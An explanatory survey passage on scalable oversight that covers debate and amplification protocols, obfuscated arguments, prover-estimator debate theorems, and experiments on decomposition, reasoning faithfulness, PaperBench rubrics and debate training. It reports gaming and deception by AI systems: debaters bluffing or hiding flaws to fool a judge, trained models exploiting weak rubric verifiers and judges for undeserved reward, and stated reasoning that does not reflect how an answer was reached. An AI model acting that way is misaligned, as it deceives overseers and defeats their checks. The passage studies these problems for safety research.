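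The search scenarios with a third answer, "not known", come closest to handling this problem. An overseer could record "not known" for almost every range of possible factors and correctly conclude that this line of questioning leaves the main question undecided. But she couldn't tell from the scenario how much work a definite answer would take, or whether a debater who claimed to know one was bluffing. For that she needs a theory that counts computational steps.

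### Why amplification is exposed too

Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but it can have the same problem if it splits a question into sub-questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. Suppose the expert H wants to know whether a large number is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and asks copies of the model X whether each range contains a factor. If X guesses "no" every time and only one range contains a factor, 999 of its answers are right, but the combined answer, that the number is prime, is wrong. H can't detect the error from these answers, because X would give the same ones if the number were prime.

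A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post makes the general point that one can't always tell a bad tree with a wrong answer from a good tree with a right answer without unpacking the whole tree. Amplification and debate were both supposed to make such unpacking unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could justify an enormous argument by exploring small parts of it. They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many flaws. In terms of complexity theory, debaters limited to polynomial time would let the overseer decide only problems in the class MA, where one party writes out a complete proof of manageable length and a checker, who may make random choices, verifies it. The original theorem, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, extended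 to PSPACE.

Many expert judgments probably don't fit within this limit. Barnes and Christiano think there are far more cases where an expert is justified in being 90 per cent confident than cases where she can write a step-by-step justification for a layperson in a reasonable time.

### Writing out the whole argument

If the problem is that nobody can search a huge implicit argument, one solution is to require the argument in full. This is the basis of doubly-efficient debate, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited the honest debater's computation. The simplest version has three steps:

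1. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later explanation of this work, gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. An AI has to find the studies, exclude those with obvious flaws and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a study has an obvious flaw takes human judgment, so checking the whole review would require many such judgments. In the debate, the AI predicts what a person would say about each study, its opponent disputes one prediction, and a person judges only that one. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the review is, and an honest debater needs little more computation than doing the review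 requires.

Obfuscation doesn't work here because Alice must write out every step in a form that people can judge, and Bob can check them all. But this can make the argument very long. An AI may have learned shortcuts that let it reach an answer in relatively few steps, none of which a person could assess. Suppose it needs 1,000 such steps, and justifying each one to a person takes 1,000 more basic steps. The full argument then has a million steps. If the shortcuts summarise patterns in the model's entire training data, the argument may be far too long to write.

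Adding a second level saves work but makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Alice writes out her own 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice expands only that one into 1,000 human-sized steps, which makes 2,000 steps in all. But Alice can fill her first list with steps that neither debater knows how to verify, one of which is wrong, and Bob has to expand them all to find it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she relies on. He would give her related problems whose answers he has secretly planted. With factoring, for instance, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask her which range contains the smaller one. If she can't answer, the judge has no reason to trust her about RSA-2048. The post says this approach works in some examples and fails in others.

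### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses which part to examine next, a choice that belonged to her opponent in earlier protocols of this kind. The debate runs as follows:

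1. Alice states an answer to the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability decides between "yes" and "no", and Alice gets a small initial reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
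4. The rule that combines the sub-claims turns these into a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in proportion.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 5 with that as the current claim.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and Alice gains or loses according to whether she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error.

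Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so a gain late in the debate outweighs earlier losses.

Suppose Alice says that a program of 1,024 lines is correct, which requires every line to be right. She splits the program in half, then splits one of the halves, and so on, until a single line is left after ten splits. The stakes double with each split, and a full error on the last line carries a penalty of one point.

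Suppose a program of 1,024 lines has exactly one wrong line, and both debaters know this but not where it is. Bob gives the whole program a 0 per cent chance of being correct, each half 50 per cent, each quarter 75 per cent, and so on down to each line, which he gives 1,023 chances in 1,024. These figures are consistent, so Alice earns nothing as the debate narrows to a single line. She can then say that Bob's estimate for that line is too low. She will nearly always be right and gain 1/1,024 of a point, but one time in 1,024 the line will be faulty and she will lose almost a whole point, so on average she gains nothing. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to name the faulty line and would almost certainly fail.

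Now suppose that every line is right and Bob bluffs with the same figures. Alice says each time that his estimate is too low. Because his figures are again consistent, she earns nothing until the last line, which the judge finds to be right, and she then gains 1/1,024 of a point. If Bob had honestly given the program a 100 per cent chance of being correct, he would have lost only the initial reward of 1/2,048, so he loses twice as much by bluffing. If he loses his nerve halfway and starts giving honest figures, they will be inconsistent with his earlier ones and he will lose points then.

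### What the theorem guarantees

The general result has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim. Let ρ (rho) measure how much errors in Bob's estimates for the sub-claims can affect the conclusion, so that a smaller ρ means a more stable decomposition. Completeness is the guarantee for an honest Alice:

Alice's average reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

The guarantee holds however much computing power Bob has, but Alice must know the right answer to every sub-claim and be able to give a stable decomposition. If each of these conditions fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

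Soundness is the guarantee against a dishonest Alice. For any permitted error η (eta), some Bob can ensure that:

Alice's average reward ≤ P(her answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Soundness doesn't require stability. However delicate and confusing a dishonest Alice makes her decomposition, Bob can still keep her reward low.

Together, the two parts give Alice an incentive to be honest. Suppose she commits to a strategy first, Bob responds as well as he can, and η is a small enough fraction ε of the guaranteed reward. Then, at equilibrium, she answers fewer than 5ε of the questions wrongly. If ε is 1 per cent, she answers more than 95 per cent of them correctly. This is an average over questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict in any particular debate.

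Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, given what she is able to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists and has limited size. Their proof starts with uninformative estimates and corrects them whenever some test based on Alice's own behaviour can distinguish them from the truth, and it shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires access to the true answers, so training would have to find a suitable Bob some other way.

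### How stable is an argument?

A decomposition is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each of Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims leads to an error of at most ρε in his implied probability for the conclusion. This must hold whatever Bob says about how the sub-claims depend on one another.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to the sensitivity analysis in a review of scientific studies, where researchers drop each study in turn and measure how much the overall conclusion changes. Suppose 100 studies support a drug, and the conclusion would change only if at least 25 of them were wrong. Bob does the most damage by claiming that exactly 25 are wrong, without saying which. His estimate for each study is then off by 25 percentage points and his estimate for the conclusion is off by 100, so ρ is 4. If a single faulty study could overturn the conclusion, ρ would be 100, because he could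 be off by one point on each study and still get the conclusion completely wrong.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, depended on a faulty definition of stability. The definition considered only cases where each of Bob's estimates stayed nearly right whatever the earlier sub-claims had turned out to be, so it left out errors that occur together. Suppose nine sound studies decide a question by majority, and Bob claims there is a 10 per cent chance that all nine are wrong at once. Each estimate is off by 10 percentage points, and so is the conclusion. If he instead gave each study an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion would be off by less than 0.1 of a point. The definition covered only independent errors like these, so it made majority voting look far safer than it is against a scheming Bob.

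The July 2026 version fixes this by measuring the error in Bob's overall probability for each sub-claim and allowing any pattern of dependence. The new ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory. The first version used values of ρ below 1, so errors shrank at each level. The new ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its sub-claims at all, so in the worst case errors never shrink. For the nine studies, ρ is 1.8, because Bob can claim that five of the nine are wrong, with any five equally likely. His error is then five-ninths on each study and 1 on the conclusion, which is 1.8 times as large.

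### When every step has to be right

Many important arguments are plain conjunctions, correct only if every step is. The program with 1,024 lines is one of them. Each split has two parts, so its width q is 2. If both parts are right, Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and that either is equally likely. He is then off by 50 points on each part and by 100 on the whole, so ρ is also 2. With d = 10, the guaranteed reward for an honest Alice is

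1/2^(10+1) = 1/2,048

To tell honest answers from dishonest ones, the permitted error η has to be smaller than this. But the bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η², which here is more than 2,048², or about 4.2 million, before counting the other factors in the bound. Checking every line would take only 1,024 checks, so for this kind of argument the theorem offers no saving over reading the whole thing.

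The paper's discussion of savings is consistent with this. If an opponent in an ordinary recursive debate chooses sub-claims at random, the honest side gains an advantage of about 1/q^d. The new protocol gives an advantage of about 1/ρ^d, so it helps with training only if ρ is much smaller than q. In a conjunction of true claims, ρ and q are always equal, because a single error would make the conclusion false.

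The condition for Bob's computation is stricter. The bound on it grows by a factor of ρ² with each level, while the number of final claims grows by a factor of q, so for a deep tree ρ has to be below the square root of q. The drug example meets this condition, because 4² is less than 100. But the bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with q, and for 100 studies that factor is more than 10⁹⁰. A real Bob might need much less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

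Factoring does much worse because it would need about 1,000 levels of halving. Alice's guaranteed reward for an honest argument of this form would then be too small for any training process to detect, so an honest debater should look for another argument, such as a primality test with a short proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use machine-checked proofs for mathematics and prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

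### Does this solve the original problem?

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading. She didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post.

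The disagreement is about what the original problem was. An overseer can always protect herself from obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be one. Barnes said she had never denied this. She was worried that the overseer would also reject honest arguments that look the same. In the theorem's terms, her worry was about completeness, which is the part that needs stability.

Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked why she wasn't more impressed, since many people might not have realised that the problem affected only completeness. His point is fair, because before this protocol a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, and a system that rewards lies is more dangerous than one that rejects some true answers. The protocol also guarantees a reward to an honest prover with a stable argument, so it doesn't simply reject whatever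 looks suspicious.

Irving said he agreed with Barnes's assessment. According to the announcement, the paper offers one route to stability, which is independent evidence, but doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. If enough independent findings support a claim, a vote among them can still be right when a few are wrong. But somebody has to establish that the findings are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could do this even for three pieces of evidence.

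Barnes also objected that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including all conjunctions. This was true of the 2025 definition. The corrected definition admits conjunctions, but the arithmetic above shows that it gives no useful guarantee for them, so her objection still holds in substance.

She sees two ways the problem might be manageable. First, it may rarely arise in practice, because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She allows that the honest debaters in her own experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might detect when debaters could find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can quickly judge whether a lemma in a primality proof is right, but not whether a range of numbers contains a factor. A protocol that detected this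 difference could accept an argument built on such lemmas and reject one built on such ranges, even if both were long and delicate. The prover-estimator protocol isn't designed to do this.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that Bob can see Alice's context or her reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model, the guarantee no longer applies. Charlie Steiner suggested that human judges might be biased, for instance by finding cheerful claims more probable. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she could steer the debate towards claims that people misjudge. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem and said the protocol alone doesn't solve it.

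### A first attempt at training

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with the protocol. The questions were about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. The estimator learned from its errors after every round of debates, and the prover earned rewards for finding claims the estimator got wrong.

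Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50 per cent.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because a model may not be able to learn, through gradual training, the incentives that work at equilibrium. Their evidence for this is weak. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment barely tested how the incentives would affect it. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and the debates were too shallow for obfuscation to arise. Guan and Hou acknowledge these limits and had no test for obfuscated arguments. But they identify a real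 gap in the theory, which proves that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to train one.

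## What have experiments with decomposition found?

Factored cognition depends on whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole argument. In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, machines did the checking, mostly on factual claims. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested the idea with people.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

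An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One such claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then defended the claim, even if it was false, with sub-claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations as evidence against each step.

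Each judge assessed a single step without reading the review or seeing the other steps. Some saw a sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others had to assume that all the sub-claims were true and estimate how likely the main claim then was, which amounts to judging an implication statement. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely enough.

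The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Accuracy reached 65 per cent when they also saw quotations, and 69 per cent when the argument had sub-claims as well. With sub-claims included, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose how sceptical the method should be after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59 and 55 per cent for arguments with sub-claims, and calling every claim false would have scored 51 per cent. The difference between 65 and 69 per cent is too small to show that the extra layer helped.

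Judges disagreed widely about the same step, which matters if one rejection is enough to reject the whole argument. If judges wrongly reject one good step in five, an argument with four good steps passes only 41 per cent of the time.

At one of the less favourable settings, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges accepted the claim even though they could see the implication statement. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review mentioned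 it. The meta-debate question that Barnes and Christiano added to debate would have let someone explain it.

Other errors came from lost context. Quotations from a film review that called the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the false claim that the film featured high-school activists, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks scattered through the review made this clear, but none was short enough to serve as a rebuttal.

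The experiment was small and exploratory. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited small trees. Some judges of the deeper trees also saw more text than judges of the shallow ones.

### Does the stated reasoning produce the answer?

Language models can split questions for themselves, and an overseer can then read the sub-questions. But the model may have reached its answer some other way. Its stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually got there. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three methods at Anthropic:

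- In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes sub-questions and answers them one after another in the same text.
- In factored decomposition, the model writes sub-questions, and separate copies answer them without seeing the main question. The model then answers the main question from the collected replies.

For example, "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" becomes one question about when The Shins formed and another about when Paramore formed. The researchers ran a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests.

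Researchers could not observe the model's real reasoning directly, so they measured the faithfulness of its stated reasoning by altering that reasoning or the question. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each step and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with only the first fifth of its reasoning, the rest probably made little difference. In another, they planted a mistake in one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. In a third, they added a remark to the question in which the user suggested a wrong answer. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the suggestion, something other than the stated reasoning influenced the answer.

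| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (0 means the answer never changes) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

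Factored decomposition was the most faithful method on all three measures, but it was also the least accurate. Its accuracy was still higher than the 79.7 per cent that the model scored when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning. A fourth test, in which the right answer to every example was "A", showed no clear difference between the methods.

The most informative result is the effect of the user's suggestion. Chain-of-thought decomposition also used sub-questions, yet it lost more accuracy than ordinary chain of thought. So the protection seems to come from the separate copies, which never saw the suggestion, rather than from the question-and-answer format. This isolation probably also explains some of the lost accuracy, because hiding the rest of the problem from a copy removes information it needs along with misleading information. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that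 the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context, then asked them again without fixing them.

Faithfulness is also different from correctness. A model that changes its answer after a planted mistake is relying on its stated reasoning, but it has failed to correct the mistake. An overseer can learn from faithful reasoning why the model answered as it did, but she still has to check whether the sub-answers support the conclusion. The study tested a single model, now very old, on questions it could mostly answer without decomposition (it got 72.8 per cent right with neither examples nor reasoning), so its results are weak evidence about questions that are too hard to answer whole.

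### Was this paper replicated?

Much of the recent work uses decomposition for grading. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The researchers turned each paper into a rubric, a tree of weighted requirements, because many small, specific requirements are easier to grade than one complicated task. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper. The requirements below it cover the methods and experiments, and the researchers kept splitting these until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. One of each paper's authors helped to write its rubric.

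The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, from 69 for the simplest paper to 1,963 for the longest. Some items are about whether the agent has written the right code, some about whether the code has run, and some about whether the results match the paper's. A requirement higher in the tree gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

score of parent = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

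Here the s's are the scores of the n requirements directly below the parent, and the w's are their weights. Suppose a rubric has three branches, one for code with weight 3 and two for experiments with weight 1 each. An agent that wrote perfect code but never ran it would score 3/5 without reproducing any result. Starace and colleagues gave credit for code so that partial progress would show up in the score.

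Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so the researchers built an AI judge. It grades each item separately, but unlike Ought's judges it also sees the paper and other parts of the rubric. Grading one attempt with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge cost about $66. Measured against human grading, the judge had an F1 of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best agent in the main experiment scored 21 per cent, but that was in 2025 and is a poor guide to how current models would do. Starace and colleagues point out that a more reliable judge would not need the rubric divided so finely. This agrees with the finding in fact-checking that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones.

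### Three tests on a real rubric

One of the 20 papers introduced functional reward encoding, a method in which a neural network, the encoder, processes samples of an agent's rewards. The paper's rubric has 437 items, of which 306 are about code, 124 about running it and only 7 about matching its results. One code item specifies how the encoder must sort rewards into 32 bins.

The main question can be taken as "Has the agent reproduced the paper?" According to Starace and colleagues, meeting every requirement below a node means meeting the node's own requirement. If so, a pass on all 437 items settles the main question. A mixture of passes and fails doesn't settle it, so the items are not jointly sufficient. For example, an agent that used 64 bins but still obtained every result in the paper would fail the item about bins, yet Starace and colleagues write that matching the results replicates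 a paper by definition.

They also fail the test of step-by-step usefulness, and more badly than the two-step argument did. A "no" to either of that argument's sub-questions at least answered the main question, but the overseer can't tell from a pass or a fail on the bins whether the agent has reproduced the paper.

The rubric preserves soundness. The judge gives 1 if the submission meets the requirement and 0 otherwise, so the item about bins doesn't presuppose that the agent built an encoder. An agent without one gets 0. This makes every item safe, but it gives a faulty encoder the same mark as a missing one.

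The rubric does much better with a different main question, "What weighted share of the requirements has the agent met?" The results on the items then determine the answer by arithmetic. Each result also narrows the answer, because a pass rules out a score of zero and a fail rules out 100 per cent. So the rubric passes all three tests for this question. Whether a high score means that the agent has reproduced the paper depends on the choice of items and weights, which the judge never grades. The papers' authors approved the rubrics, but Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics would have been equally valid and that theirs may have loopholes.

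### Learning to satisfy the items

PaperBench hides its rubrics from the agents. But developers also use rubrics to train models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. A model then has thousands of chances to learn what earns credit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Another model, the verifier, decided which rubric items a reply satisfied, and the reward was those items' share of the rubric's total weight.

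To find out whether the credit was deserved, the researchers had three stronger models judge the same replies by the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the items the trained model had just begun to get credit for were rejected by all three stronger judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. The reward kept rising throughout, but on a separate medical benchmark the model improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gains. With a better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of undeserved credit stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't grow.

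The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds. In 36 per cent, the item had several parts and the reply satisfied only some of them. For example, an item might require a reply to name a drug and its main side effect, and the verifier would give credit for the drug alone. Splitting such items further would probably help. In another 35 per cent, the verifier gave credit for something the reply hadn't stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a loose match, such as a reply on the right topic that didn't make the required point. Finer splitting seems less likely to help with these two kinds. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

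A good verifier did not solve the whole problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's when they compared the replies without rubrics. The trained model's replies had become more complete, since many rubric items reward mentioning something, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judges were also AI models, so their preferences are not direct evidence of what a doctor would prefer. Still, this looks like a failure of joint sufficiency, because the replies satisfied more of the items but the items left out much of what makes a reply good.

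*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which an independent measure of quality rises and then falls while the training score keeps improving. It proposes leaving out a random selection of rubric items at each training step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template, but this can't add an item that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. *MetaRubric*'s method resembles dynamic decomposition, because the items change with the answers so far, but it also gives the model some influence over the questions it will face.

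### Rewarding the split itself

In the experiments with iterated amplification, a fixed algorithm chose the sub-questions, but newer systems let the model choose them. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a single model to delegate parts of a task to copies of itself, which may delegate in turn. Each copy is rewarded according to whether it succeeds at its own part, so a bad split affects the reward only through its effect on later results.

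*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) builds on this method by also rewarding how well the task is split. It treats decomposing a task, solving the parts and evaluating the solutions as separate abilities, and reports evidence that each needs its own training signal. This fits Harth's point that finding a good decomposition can itself be a hard problem.

The design has a weakness for oversight because the same model learns both to split the task and to evaluate the work, so a model that left out an awkward sub-question might also approve the omission. Both papers aim to make agents succeed at more tasks, and neither gives an overseer an independent check on the split.

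### Debates with a weaker judge

Researchers have also used debate to train capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided.

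Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy didn't fall. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the training used the correct answers. Avoiding the decline matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because an overseer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

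The result depended on a 150-word limit for each critique. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

People have also judged debates between models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments. The debates were about little-known facts in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. When a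 single adviser argued for one side, accuracy didn't improve.

This is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The paper also describes the benefit as carrying over to related questions that the debate hadn't covered, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was far from statistically significant. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be due to chance.

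Neither experiment has the recursive structure that makes debate a form of decomposition. The critic objects to a whole solution, and the human judges read an entire short exchange. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, considers this a general weakness of the evidence. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he recalled that the original proposal was for dozens of rounds, but models in 2024 and early 2025 gained nothing after about two. He also described an experiment in which the judge could see whether the debaters' quotations from a hidden text were genuine. Honest debaters still won after the experimenters removed this check, even though a good liar could then have invented quotations. Irving concluded that the models were either poor liars or inclined to tell the truth.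 Carro and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, and required each debater to keep to its assigned position because models trained to be truthful might otherwise start agreeing with each other.

In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Irving still cited the physics debates that Barnes ran at OpenAI as his human evidence. He said that nobody has a good solution to the obfuscated arguments that appeared in those debates. In a forum comment, he wrote that later oversight experiments had been too weak to detect this problem, and that he hoped for more debates with human participants and for datasets that probe it. The experiment by Carro and colleagues has human participants, but its 100-word turns about a single fact leave little room for an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

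### Valid splits against invalid ones

None of these experiments compares decompositions that satisfy a logic of questions with decompositions that don't. Ought varied the depth of the trees, Radhakrishnan and colleagues varied how much each worker could see, and Mahmoud and colleagues varied the verifier. To test the logic, researchers would need to sort several decompositions of the same main question by which of the three tests they pass, and have the same workers answer all of them. They would also have to match the sub-questions for difficulty, because a valid list of hard questions could easily do worse than an invalid list of easy ones.

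The choice of main questions would matter too. Yes-or-no questions erotetically imply few of their natural sub-questions. For example, the question about the two bands doesn't imply "When was The Shins formed?" An experiment that used only yes-or-no main questions would therefore count most good splits as invalid, and might lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the logic is useless. Questions with several possible answers, such as which of five changes caused a fault, would be a fairer test of erotetic implication.

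Of the three tests, preserved soundness seems most likely to make a difference, because language models often accept false presuppositions. Researchers could check this easily by giving one group of workers a loaded sub-question and another group the same sub-question with "none of these" added. A harder experiment would have someone choose the sub-questions to mislead. Ought's experts defended false claims, but only in small trees with a second expert ready to object, and nobody has measured how badly a skilled and dishonest splitter could mislead people using only true sub-answers.

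## Could a machine check that a decomposition is valid?

To compare valid splits with invalid ones, experimenters would first have to tell them apart. If the questions were written in a formal language, a program could do much of the sorting. It would take a main question, some premises and a proposed sub-question, and check whether they meet the soundness and narrowing conditions of erotetic implication.

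### Two runs by hand

Leszczyńska-Jasion (2018), in *From Questions to Proofs*, gives an example small enough to check on paper. Someone wonders whether Ann is in the bedroom or the living room. He can hear her, so he asks whether her voice is coming from the bedroom or the living room. Both questions are risky, because Ann might be in the kitchen. Suppose he accepts two premises:

1. Ann's voice comes from the bedroom if and only if she is in the bedroom.
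2. Ann's voice comes from the living room if and only if she is in the living room.

Four statements matter here, and there are 16 ways for them to be true or false. Both premises hold in only four of these cases:

| Case | Ann in bedroom | Ann in living room | Voice from bedroom | Voice from living room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
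| 4 | No | No | No | No |

To test soundness, the program finds the cases where the main question has a true answer, which are cases 1 to 3. In each case, her voice comes from at least one of the rooms, so the sub-question has a true answer too. To test narrowing, the program checks each answer to the sub-question. Her voice comes from the bedroom in cases 1 and 2, and she is there in both. It comes from the living room in cases 1 and 3, and she is there in both, so the step passes.

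Case 1 puts Ann in two rooms at once because no premise forbids it. This is harmless here, but it shows that the program has only the facts somebody gives it.

Without the second premise, soundness fails. The premises don't include the fact that he can hear Ann, so she could be sitting silently in the living room. The main question would then have a true answer and the remaining premise would be true, but her voice would come from neither room. Narrowing also fails, because her voice might come from a phone in the living room while she is out, so the answer "from the living room" no longer guarantees that she is in either room. Most people would take the missing premise for granted, but a checker would reject the step and could print both counterexamples, which suggest what to add.

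### What the test costs

Classical propositional logic deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". In this logic, a program can test erotetic implication without any special machinery for questions, as Wiśniewski notes in his slides. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the answers to the main question, B₁ to Bₘ the answers to the sub-question, and X the premises. The two conditions become:

(soundness) X and "A₁ or … or Aₙ" together entail "B₁ or … or Bₘ"

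(narrowing) for each B, X and B together entail an "or" of some but not all of the A's

These are ordinary entailments, so existing software for propositional logic can test them. If a group of answers is sure to contain a true one, so is any larger group that includes it. The program therefore needs to try only the groups that leave out a single answer. A main question with 20 answers has 20 such groups, out of more than a million that contain some but not all of the answers. For a yes-or-no sub-question, that makes at most 41 entailments to test.

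Each test can still be slow. Ann's four statements give 16 cases to check, but 20 statements give about a million and 100 give more than 10³⁰. Programs called SAT solvers skip most of this work and often handle formulas with many thousands of variables. But propositional entailment is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. For instance, one could write "RSA-2048 has no factor below X" as a very long propositional formula, and a solver would probably never finish. If the program ran out of time, an overseer would therefore have to treat the step as unchecked, even if it was valid.

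### Why first-order logic is harder

Many questions involve "all" or "some", such as "Is every bolt in this bridge sound?" First-order logic can express them, but no program can decide first-order entailment in every case. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this independently in 1936. For any computer program, we can write first-order statements that describe how it runs and that entail "this program eventually stops" exactly when it does. A procedure that decided entailment could therefore be used to predict whether any given program stops. No procedure can do that, because someone could use it to write a program that gets a prediction about itself and then does the opposite.

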